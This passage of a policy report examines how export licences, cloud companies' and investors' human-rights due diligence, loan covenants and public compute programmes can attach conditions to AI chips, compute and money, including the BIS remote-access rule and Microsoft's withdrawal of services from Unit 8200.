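All these rules concerned the movement of goods. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent them abroad without an export licence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026).

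BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule of 19 November, attaches the condition to the chips rather than treating every rental as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

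The condition also continues after the sale. A data centre that later takes on such customers needs a licence when it crosses the threshold, even if its operator had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the condition either. Morrison Foerster explains that the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

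One H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 758 have a combined TPP of 11,994,592, and adding one more would exceed the threshold. The table converts the limits in the different rules into numbers of H100s.

| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Main controlled category, per chip | 4,800 | 0.3 |
| January 2026 ceiling for China, per chip | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| Remote-access threshold, November 2026 | 12,000,000 | 758 |
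| Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, per customer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule's country quota | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |

At the 40% rate of use assumed in the previous section, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. In 90 days they could complete about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

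There are good reasons to set the threshold low. The rule is meant to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and running a model can take far fewer chips. A low threshold also makes it harder to split up a training run. The 32,500 chips that could finish a 10²⁶ run in 90 days would have to be spread over at least 43 separate data centres to stay under it. But the rule also catches mid-sized Chinese companies that are far from the frontier.

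Operators can't avoid the threshold just by dividing chips among buildings. The rule adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of three sites, each site provides 6.3 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but linked sites would count together as 19 million. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

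Under the headquarters and parent-company tests, a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. To apply these tests, exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in Macau or a D:5 country. These checks are broader than the tests themselves. A Singapore company with a 30% Chinese shareholder might not have a Chinese parent, but its supplier must still find the shareholder and work out whether that shareholder controls the company.

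BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption is one of the few provisions that depend on what the AI does. It requires operators to know what their customers are running, which can change quickly, since a cluster used to rank videos could be used to train a language model a month later.

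The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The hypothetical company in Johor now needs a licence for its 5,000 chips even if it has no Chinese customers. It wouldn't need one if its parent were headquartered in the United States and the exporter filed monthly reports. Huxiu adds that BIS will consider the country's own export controls and how well it cooperates, so a government's poor record can hurt a careful company's application.

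The 90-day deadline for data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold falls on 17 February 2027. The threat of losing future chips is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but weak for one that expects to run its current chips until they wear out.

### Human rights as a reason for refusal

BIS has also used its licensing power against surveillance companies. In October 2019 it added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were public security bodies and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. In 2020 BIS told its reviewers to consider human rights in nearly all licence applications.

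BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites high-tech surveillance and weapons of mass destruction as reasons to control advanced chips, and the Diffusion Rule warned that AI could assist human rights violations through mass surveillance.

A list is easy for exporters to use because the government investigates the abuse and the exporter only has to check a name. But BIS can list a company only after learning what it is doing, and other companies can do the same work until BIS lists them too. The January 2026 rule has this weakness. Its certifications exclude anyone on the Entity List and military users, which BIS defines to include national police forces. A private company that sells crowd-monitoring software to city governments could pass if it isn't listed, although a reviewer could still refuse the licence.

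Cloud services are harder to control on these grounds. Carnegie Endowment's *Restricting Exports of Cloud Services to Human Rights Violators* observes that nobody has a clear way to assess how a customer's use of the cloud contributes to abuse. A police force might use the same account for its payroll and for matching faces. If a government bars cloud companies from a whole country, it also cuts off people who use those services to trade, study or organise politically, and the abusive customer may move to a supplier with weaker checks. Cloud companies argue that they have more influence over a customer's conduct while they still serve that customer. They also want governments to distinguish services that directly support abuse from general-purpose ones, which seems fair in principle but still requires knowing what the customer does.

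The remote-access rule does little to solve this, because it selects customers by where they are headquartered and how much computing power they rent. It does not cover a surveillance contractor based in a friendly country, however large. A Chinese contractor can rent up to 758 H100s from a data centre with no other Chinese customers, and facial recognition can run on far fewer. A human-rights reviewer might also question the exemption for recommender systems, given the complaints that Facebook's recommendations spread incitement against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

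### Could licences carry safety conditions?

The January 2026 rule, the clearest example of what BIS asks about, requires nine certifications. Four cover the chips and their supply to American customers, four cover who will use the chips, and one covers the site's physical security. None covers what models the recipient will train, whether it will test them for dangerous capabilities, or whether the models will treat people fairly. The Diffusion Rule required far more on security but had the same focus.

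Strict site security helps with safety to some extent. Safety researchers also want data centres to be hard to steal from, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But developers can still train a dangerous model at a perfectly secure site.

BIS could easily write a tenth certification. For example, it could require the exporter to confirm that the recipient will submit any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to an independent laboratory, which would test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. BIS already relies on certifications, outside laboratories and restrictions on trained models. An administration could probably also find a legal basis, since the statute covers foreign policy as well as national security. The Diffusion Rule quoted a presidential memorandum warning that harm from AI "could occur even without malicious intent"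 if systems lack protections.

The laboratory would find it much harder to test whether a model is safe than to test a chip. A chip tester checks whether the chip exceeds its published specification, but there is no agreed equivalent for a safe model. BIS also grants the licence before the model exists, so it would have to check again after training, when the recipient would already have the chips.

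Export licences would also miss many of the most important developers. An American company that trains its models in the United States doesn't need one, so a safety condition would bind a laboratory in Abu Dhabi but not its larger competitors in California. For Chinese laboratories, the condition would conflict with the purpose of the controls, because officials who want to slow down China's AI have little reason to give a laboratory more compute for testing its models well.

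Frequent changes are another problem. Between October 2024 and November 2026, BIS introduced all four of these designs and repealed one before anyone had to comply. It can act quickly because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first. A safety condition would therefore be as easy to drop as to add, and a company may hesitate to build a testing programme for a rule that might not last two years.

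The validated end-user scheme looks like the most suitable place to start. The United States is willing to supply the companies in it, which want new chips every year and accept continuing checks in return. BIS could make safety testing a condition of keeping validated end-user status, so it would not have to judge a model before it exists.

Even there, each new condition would draw on the same limited leverage. The recipient in the first section's example would spend up to $10 million on compliance. If security and customer checks already cost it $8 million, it would cheat rather than spend more than $2 million on safety testing. Officials whose priority is to keep chips away from China might not want to use any of that leverage for safety.

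## Human-rights due diligence by cloud companies and investors

Under export licensing, a government decides who can receive a product. Human-rights advocates want suppliers to use their own judgement too, because a customer can hold every licence it needs and still abuse human rights. They think anyone who supplies an input to AI should use their leverage to address harms linked to that input. A cloud company can threaten to close an account, and an investor can withhold the next round of funding. Advocates use the term "due diligence" for the continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and answering for such harms.

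### Cause, contribution and linkage

This position usually rests on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles create no legal duties, but they set out how a company should respond to a harm according to its role in it.

| Involvement | Invented example at a cloud company | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | It leaks its customers' private files | Stop, and remedy the harm |
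| Contributing | It builds a tracking system for a police force known to persecute dissidents | Stop its own part, press the police to stop theirs, and remedy its share of the harm |
| Directly linked | A customer with a clean record uses ordinary storage for blackmail | Press the customer to stop |

Only a company that causes or contributes to harm is expected to provide a remedy, such as compensation, so a supplier has good reason to say it is only linked to the harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, illustrates the boundary in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* of February 2026. Suppose a company sells an employer software that monitors workers' moods and messages. The employer has a reported record of unlawful union busting and uses the software to find and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed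 to the harm because the product was likely to cause harm, lacked safeguards and went to a customer with a bad record. If a university gets the same software for a productivity study and secretly monitors its staff, the seller hasn't contributed, because it had no reason to expect this.

John Ruggie, who wrote the Principles, later described contribution and linkage as two ends of a continuum. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled the harm, whether it should have known, and what it did in response. A company that rents out plain storage is therefore usually closer to linkage than one that supplies ready-made face recognition, whose uses are easier to foresee. A company that learns of a harm and carries on as before may move from linkage to contribution.

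### The OECD's six steps

The OECD sorts companies into three groups. Group 1 supplies inputs to AI, including data, chips, cloud computing and capital. Group 2 builds and runs AI systems, and Group 3 uses them. Cloud providers and venture funds belong to Group 1, but a cloud company that trains its own models also belongs to Group 2.

Suppose a start-up makes software that uses camera footage and staff messages to rate warehouse workers. It wants to rent 500 GPUs from a cloud company and raise $20 million from a venture fund.

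The first step is to build responsible conduct into policies and management. The cloud company makes a senior manager responsible, tells customers what it expects of them, and sets up a pre-qualification process, a check that customers or suppliers must pass before the company does business with them. The OECD recommends such checks "where feasible" and wants companies to adapt them to the risk. The fund would write similar expectations into its investment policy.

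The second step is to identify harms. A cloud company with thousands of customers can't investigate them all, so the OECD suggests flagging high-risk sales for closer review and letting the rest proceed. A company could add this to the checks it already makes for sanctions and export controls. It should flag software that may put people out of work. The cloud company would then ask the start-up which risks it has found, how it ranked them, what it has done about them and whether it offers any remedy. If the start-up won't answer, the cloud company can turn to academic studies, safety ratings or reports by campaign groups. The fund would include the same risks in its investment analysis and might talk to warehouse workers or their union.

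In the third step, the two suppliers act on what they have found. They might agree a plan with the start-up that sets measures of progress and requires it to stop analysing private messages within three months. In the fourth step they check whether the start-up has followed the plan, and in the fifth they publish what they found and did, as far as commercial confidentiality allows. The sixth step is remedy, and the cloud company's role depends on its involvement. If it contributed to a worker's unfair dismissal, it should help remedy the harm, but if it was only linked to the dismissal, it should press the start-up to do so.

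According to the OECD, a supplier can use its leverage over a customer by talking to the customer's managers, putting its expectations into the contract, offering longer contracts or future orders for good conduct, involving regulators, or warning that it may end the relationship. A supplier with too little leverage should try to build more, for instance by acting with other suppliers within the limits of competition law. Even after selling a product, it can withhold updates, customer support or access to the servers the product runs on.

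The OECD treats ending a business relationship as a last resort, which a company should consider when attempts to reduce the harm have failed, when no such attempt is feasible, or when the harm is severe enough. Before leaving, the company should consider whom its departure might hurt. Staying is often better if the customer shows a realistic prospect of improving. The OECD also accepts that some relationships can't be ended, since only a handful of firms make advanced chips or general-purpose models. It advises companies that stay for this reason to keep monitoring the problem and revisit the decision later, and suggests they may want to explain publicly why they stayed.

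The same concentration gives the few large suppliers unusual leverage over everyone else. The OECD calls such firms "control points" and recommends concentrating due diligence on them. A smaller company can check whether a chip maker or model developer does its own due diligence instead of investigating every firm further up the supply chain. But a small customer has almost no way to act if it finds the chip maker's answers unsatisfactory.

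### The dispute over a list of harms

OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups that lobbied for stronger text, calls the OECD's guidance disappointing. It objects that the guidance doesn't list the range of harms AI can do to workers, other people and the environment, with examples of each. It also says the guidance fails to draw attention to repressive governments as users of AI. It still values the guidance for applying all six due-diligence steps to investors and infrastructure companies, and for including remedy and consultation with affected people, which other AI standards often neglect.

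The OECD says it chose a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the guidance would not go out of date, and because other frameworks already describe the risks and not every risk matters to every company. This is reasonable for guidance meant to cover both data-labelling firms and pension funds, but it leaves each company to choose its own standard. A cloud company whose largest customers are governments may prefer not to examine those customers first. The OECD names intelligence and law enforcement agencies among the users that affect risk, but none of the scenarios it uses to explain when a company causes, contributes to or is linked to harm has a government as the customer.

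### What the law requires

The guidance is voluntary. Governments that have signed up to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must maintain a National Contact Point, an office where anyone can file a complaint about a company. The office offers mediation and publishes a final statement, but it can't make the company pay or change anything.

The European Union came closest to making this kind of due diligence compulsory with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024. In 2025 it postponed the first duties by a year. In early 2026 it postponed them again, to July 2029, and limited them to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. Foreign companies are covered if they have more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. The amendments also removed the common EU rules on civil liability and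 the duty to end a harmful relationship as a last resort, though a company may still have to suspend the relationship. National authorities will be able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

The directive will probably still cover the largest American cloud companies, but not the relevant part of their business, which is what customers do with their services. It applies mainly to a company's own operations and its suppliers. Further down the chain, it covers only firms that distribute, transport or store the company's products on its behalf, so it excludes customers who use a service. Amazon would have to look for abuses in the factories that build its servers, but not in what a police force runs on them. For banks and other regulated financial firms, the directive also excludes the recipients of their money.

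National laws have similar limits. France's 2017 duty of vigilance law and Germany's supply chain law, in force since 2023, focus on subsidiaries and suppliers. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) analysed more than a dozen enacted and pending laws of this kind and found that some apply to AI companies but many are written for physical goods. The United States has no comprehensive law of this kind. Export controls on surveillance firms are binding, but they restrict whom a supplier can sell to and don't require it to investigate.

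### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a cloud company withdrawing services over human rights involves Microsoft and Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit.

According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit then stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls there. Its own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but it wanted to store "a million calls an hour". Israeli intelligence sources said the army used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza and as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several also said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Leaked documents indicated that by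 July 2025 Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may not have belonged to the unit.

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once, after earlier press reports and protests by employees. It examined documents, interviewed dozens of staff and hired an outside firm. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms (Microsoft, 2025).

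The new investigation, by +972 Magazine, the Guardian and the Hebrew site Local Call, appeared on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

Microsoft's standard contract terms, including its Acceptable Use Policy and AI code of conduct, applied to the ministry as they do to any customer. They require human oversight and access controls, and forbid uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law prohibits. Microsoft interprets them as also prohibiting mass surveillance of civilians. It could therefore act without a special clause, and it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate.

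Microsoft could see much less of what the customer was doing. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, states that neither the company nor its investigators opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft also promises customers privacy. They worked from Microsoft's business records. These showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services, which supported parts of the press reports. Smith, the company's president, acknowledged in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, that the journalists' sources had information the company couldn't access. Microsoft also can't see how customers use its software on their own machines, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

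IPJC (2026), a Catholic social-justice group, published a shareholder proposal complaining that the press, not Microsoft's own due diligence, had found the misuse. Customer privacy explains only part of that failure. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in the unit, worked with it daily, and managers at the Israeli subsidiary knew the unit was running out of space for audio files. Microsoft denies that it knew about the surveillance. If the sources are right, the company could have learned a good deal by questioning its own staff more closely, without opening any recordings.

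It also had a financial reason not to ask, since the partnership was expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to internal documents from 2023.

Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry, including software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services such as translation. It also kept helping to protect Israel from cyberattacks. This followed the OECD's preference for a measured response, but in May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to go further and suspend all business tied to serious abuses.

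The withdrawal seems to have done the unit little harm. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, report that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, several weeks before Microsoft acted, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, reports that Israeli officials told local media they had backed up the data and the army's capabilities were undamaged. One source had told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been much cheaper than using Microsoft's.

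In the first section's model, the substitute was worth nearly as much as the resource, so the threat of losing the resource could not have changed the unit's conduct much. Microsoft did stop its own part in the surveillance, as a company that contributes to harm should under the Guiding Principles. Whether it contributed is arguable, but if the reports of a customised system and daily engineering work are accurate, it was closer to contributing than a company that only rented out disk space. If it did contribute, it would also owe a remedy to the people whose calls were recorded, and its account of the affair doesn't offer them one.

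Microsoft promised better procedures. It is strengthening its reviews before signing national-security contracts, re-examining its policies as conflicts develop, and training employees to recognise misuse. It has opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously and will change how it oversees staff with security clearances from foreign governments, according to a Guardian report in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points out that nobody examined the contents of the data and that Microsoft's account omits staff departures at its Israeli subsidiary.

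The pre-contract review is probably the most useful of these measures. Before signing, a supplier can ask what a customer wants to store and why it needs a customised system, and can refuse without cutting anyone off from their data. After signing, it depends on billing records and tips. The Global Network Initiative's *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026), an account of a meeting between companies and civil-society groups, similarly concludes that a company should first examine a government's human-rights record if it may not be able to see how that government uses its services. Allegations are also much easier to investigate when they concern a single product, customer and harm.

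### The Google and Amazon contract

Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion. The customers include the defence ministry and the internal security agency. Neither company is known to have withdrawn any service.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that Google and Amazon have enough information to act on the human-rights risks of Project Nimbus, their cloud contract with the Israeli government. Before Google signed the contract, its lawyers and policy staff reportedly warned that its cloud services could be linked to human-rights abuses. EFF wants the companies to publish an independent assessment and to suspend services where there is a credible risk of serious harm, even without proof of misuse. It concedes that conclusive public evidence of misuse has not emerged for every company,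 but calls waiting for it "willful blindness". Google says that Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" and that its standard Acceptable Use Policy applies.

The contract may prevent the companies from acting. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on leaked documents, that it forbids Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting the Israeli government's access, even if the government breaks their terms of service. They also reported that Microsoft had bid for the work and that refusing some Israeli demands had hurt its chances. Google denies evading its legal obligations, and the full contract isn't public. If the reports are accurate, Google and Amazon gave up their leverage before they delivered anything, while Microsoft insisted on keeping its leverage and didn't get the contract.

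Other governments may make similar demands. The Global Network Initiative notes that the US government designated the AI developer Anthropic a "supply chain risk", apparently in large part because Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the government could use its models. The company sued in response.

### Conditions in a loan

Lenders attached social and environmental conditions to financing long before cloud companies attached them to computing. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that funds private companies, issued its Performance Standards in 2006 and revised them in 2012. The eight standards cover risk management, labour, pollution, community safety, resettlement, biodiversity, Indigenous peoples and cultural heritage. The Equator Principles, which ten banks launched in 2003, apply these standards to commercial lending, mainly in countries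 whose own laws are weaker. The Principles cover project finance (loans repaid from a single project's own income) for projects costing at least $10 million.

A bank first places a project in category A (severe or irreversible risks), B (limited risks) or C (few or no risks). For category A and many category B projects, the borrower pays for an assessment, an independent consultant reviews it, and the bank and borrower agree on an action plan with deadlines to fix any shortcomings. The loan contract makes this plan a covenant, or binding promise, and the borrower reports at least once a year. If the borrower breaks the covenant, the bank first works with it on a solution. If the breach isn't fixed within an agreed period, the bank can declare a default and demand its money back.

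A bank also usually pays out a construction loan in instalments, so it can withhold the next one if the borrower breaches the terms. Once it has paid the last, its main remaining threat is to declare a default, which could bankrupt the project and leave the bank with a half-empty building instead of repayments. The bank therefore has good reason to forgive a breach it would not have accepted at the start.

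An International Finance Corporation (IFC) loan in India shows that a borrower can break a loan's conditions and still complete the project. In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million towards a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat. The loan agreement included an environmental and social plan and allowed the IFC to withdraw its support if the company broke it. The IFC's own watchdog later found that the company had not followed the plan and criticised the IFC's supervision, but the plant opened anyway. When local fishermen and farmers sued, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that the IFC did not have absolute immunity. The lower courts still dismissed the case.

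The evidence on how the Equator Principles affected banks is better than the evidence on how they affected projects. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) compared banks that had adopted the Principles with banks that hadn't. The adopters were larger and had stronger social and environmental policies, which fits the idea that big, visible banks join to protect their reputations. The comparison doesn't show that joining improved any projects. Banks with better policies may have been more likely to join, and developers of the worst projects may borrow elsewhere. A convincing test would compare similar projects with and without Equator lenders, using pollution or resettlement records. The banks' own public reports can't replace those records because they mostly count the projects in each category.

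The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States is a well-known failure of the Principles. Most of the banks that financed it had adopted them, but the Principles then treated compliance with American law as sufficient. The Standing Rock Sioux and other tribes opposed the pipeline as a threat to their water and sacred sites. In March 2017 the Dutch bank ING sold its $120 million share of the loan, but the pipeline began operating about two months later. The banks later strengthened their rules on Indigenous peoples, so public pressure changed the standard even though ING's exit didn't stop the project. Banks can also leave the group easily, as four of the largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, did in 2024.

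These standards already apply to some AI infrastructure, since a large data centre costs far more than $10 million. A lender following them would ask about water, noise, land and construction workers, but they give it no reason to ask which models the data centre will train.

### What investors ask of AI companies

The OECD recommends that investors ask AI companies about their due diligence, raise concerns in private meetings, and file shareholder resolutions if necessary. If this fails, they can vote against directors or sell their shares. The OECD sees early-stage investors as having the most leverage, because they help shape a company's plans. Investors have a lot of capital to attach conditions to, as venture investment in AI rose from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024.

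Investors' actual requests have been modest. In 2023 more than 35 venture firms signed the Responsible AI Commitments of the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs. They promised to make reasonable efforts to consult the commitments when assessing start-ups and to encourage portfolio companies to test their systems and forecast risks, but they didn't promise to refuse money to companies that declined. A coalition of investors has approached 44 digital companies, concentrating on those without public AI principles. The OECD credits this effort with helping to persuade 14 more companies to announce principles, which brought the total to 47 out of 150. Publishing principles is a very easy condition to meet, and it shows little about how a company behaves.

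Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in thousands of companies, expects boards to take responsibility for AI, companies to be open about how they use it, and managers to assess its risks to people. The IFC, a development bank, published a draft technology code of conduct in 2020, but the Performance Standards that its borrowers must meet still date from 2012 and set no tests for AI systems.

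Shareholders have put the most pressure on Microsoft. In July 2025, a group of 60 investors holding $80 million of its shares, about 0.002% of the company, asked it to review how it monitors customers who misuse AI. In December, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of Microsoft's largest shareholders, supported an unsuccessful resolution calling for a report on the human-rights risks of operating in certain countries.

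A few investors have withdrawn money. In December 2022 Norway's central bank excluded Cognyte, an Israeli maker of surveillance software, from the country's sovereign wealth fund because of the risk that it was contributing to serious human-rights violations. In October 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold about $24 million of shares in Palantir, an American data-analysis company, over concerns that its AI-based policing systems for Israel could violate international law. Storebrand said Palantir had not answered its questions.

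Selling listed shares has little direct effect on a company, because another investor buys them and the company loses no cash. A venture fund that refuses to invest does withhold money, but such refusals are usually private and hard to count. No investor or development bank appears to have publicly refused money to a leading AI developer, or withdrawn it, because the developer failed to meet a safety or human-rights requirement.

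Large investors may also find it impractical to apply their rules to the biggest technology companies. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the sovereign wealth fund's ethical exclusions while the government reviewed them. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet because of their work for Israel. Those three made up so much of the world's stock market that the fund could not have tracked it without them.

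## Conditions on public money, public compute and government contracts

Governments also support AI developers through grants, tax breaks, free time on supercomputers and contracts to buy AI systems. Supporters of conditions want developers to provide public benefits in return, such as safer models or protection from higher electricity bills. They disagree about whether governments should threaten to withdraw existing support or offer new rewards.

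### Binding terms or rewards

The AI Now Institute is a research group critical of large technology companies. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* calls on Congress to repeal federal subsidies for data centres, then attach binding conditions to any support that remains, including grants, loans, tax exemptions, favourable tariffs and fast-tracked permits. A company that accepted any of this support would have to pay the full cost of the electricity generation and transmission that serve it. It would have to buy zero-emission, non-nuclear electricity for every hour of the year and do without diesel generators. It could not spend the money on share buybacks, or pay any executive more than $5 million until comprehensive regulations on data centres were in place.

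A company that broke a condition would automatically repay a proportional share of its support. For example, a data centre that received $40 million for promising 200 permanent jobs but created only 150 would owe $10 million. The institute would not accept a company's own statement as proof, so officials could count the jobs from unemployment-insurance wage records. The limits would apply to a parent company and all its subsidiaries together, so the parent couldn't escape them by moving the project into a shell company.

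The CHIPS Act is one reason for this strictness. Under it, the Commerce Department only encouraged chip makers to avoid buybacks, and gave one of its first awards, worth $35 million, to BAE Systems during the company's multibillion-dollar buyback programme.

Most of these terms would protect a data centre's workers and neighbours but do little about the models that companies train there. But for federal land, the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that public research institutions own the data centres and that nobody be allowed to use them for weapons research, predictive policing or immigration enforcement.

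In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues for rewards, partly because he sees little support in Washington for mandates. He proposes a tax credit for safety research and another, of perhaps 10%, for customers of certified AI services. Under an "AI Safety Charter", which would act as a market guarantee, developers that lead on safety would get priority in government procurement, faster security clearances and access to public datasets. He also proposes that the president award a medal to about three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety methods.

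His main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. He argues that the credit changed how companies that already had plenty of money spent it. He thinks AI developers need a similar incentive because OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured but, he writes, gave the team 1% to 2%. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the Act also granted seven years of market exclusivity for approved drugs, which may have mattered more than the credit.

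A credit can also pay for work that companies would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $110 million. The government pays $22 million for $10 million of extra research. If the credit covered only the increase, the government would pay $2 million.

Arbel accepts that officials may struggle to tell safety research from ordinary product development. He relies on attestations and audits, and thinks it would be irrational for a company to design an elaborate scheme to capture a modest subsidy. But a company might not need such a scheme, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and sales. The company could honestly claim the credit for research it wanted to do for commercial reasons.

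The two proposals differ most here. AI Now expects companies to evade any term that relies on their word, whereas Arbel expects their safety-minded staff to make good use of extra support. A government could still combine the two by paying Arbel's credit only on evidence that meets AI Now's standard of proof.

### What public compute programmes ask of their users

Several governments already give researchers and small companies free or cheap compute. The United States runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which pools government supercomputers with credits and services donated by companies. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists who is eligible, and the NAIRR Pilot call sets out award winners' duties. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes the three routes to using Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR). UKRI is the national research funder,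 and Isambard-AI is a supercomputer in Bristol.

| Programme | Who can apply | How access works | What the user owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | US-based researchers and educators, non-profits, public agencies, start-ups | Monthly decisions, 12-month projects | Updates after one and three months, a three-page final report, publishable results |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | Companies under one call; researchers, public bodies and companies under another | Rolling assessment for smaller awards, two cut-off dates a month for the largest | Acknowledgement, help with publicity events, a final report |
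| UK AIRR | Researchers, and small and medium-sized UK companies | 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours over 3 to 12 months | Public information about the award, reports on outcomes |

The United States and the United Kingdom also want the benefits of public compute to be shared or kept at home. The US NAIRR Pilot requires all results to be open and publishable, and tells researchers who expect commercial inventions to deal directly with the organisation providing the computers. British projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*.

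The IndiaAI Mission subsidises up to 40% of the cost when start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies rent chips from approved commercial suppliers. It funds work on safe AI separately. Davies and Vipra (2025) warn in *Computing Commons* that voucher schemes like this risk simply subsidising incumbent companies. But because the cloud company receives the money, the government can attach conditions for that company as well as for the voucher holder.

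Safety reviews are much less prominent in these programmes than reporting duties. For the smallest European awards, EuroHPC JU completes an eligibility check and a technical assessment within two working days, which leaves little time to consider what a model might do. NAIRR's first call, in January 2024, was for projects on safe and trustworthy AI, which made safety a research topic rather than a standard that every model had to meet. UKRI's grant terms, reproduced in Isambard's *Schedule 1*, make the research organisation accountable for its project. A university can send a doubtful project to its ethics committee, but a start-up may not have one.

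Penalties are also limited because compute can't be taken back once it has been used. The operator of a supercomputer can close an account and cancel the remaining hours. At the US Department of Energy's laboratories, projects that file progress reports late can lose the right to run jobs. But by the time a final report is due, the user has had all its hours. The programme can then refuse the user's next application, which matters to a university group that applies every year but not to a start-up that has since raised money and moved to a commercial cloud.

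Davies and Vipra, who interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts, recommend that governments explore conditions on users. Larger awards can carry more demanding conditions. Britain's award of 20,000 chip-hours for small companies is worth $40,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If the gatekeeper catches a quarter of breaches, a start-up that would otherwise have to rent the chips will spend up to $10,000 on compliance. That easily covers a short report, but probably not a serious outside audit. The largest British awards, of 1.4 million chip-hours, are worth $2.8 million and would support up to $700,000 of compliance work at the same detection rate. It would make sense to keep the light terms for small awards and require safety testing only for large ones.

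### The government as a customer

Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government use, so a clause in those contracts applies to many suppliers. The GSA began circulating a clause on AI in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

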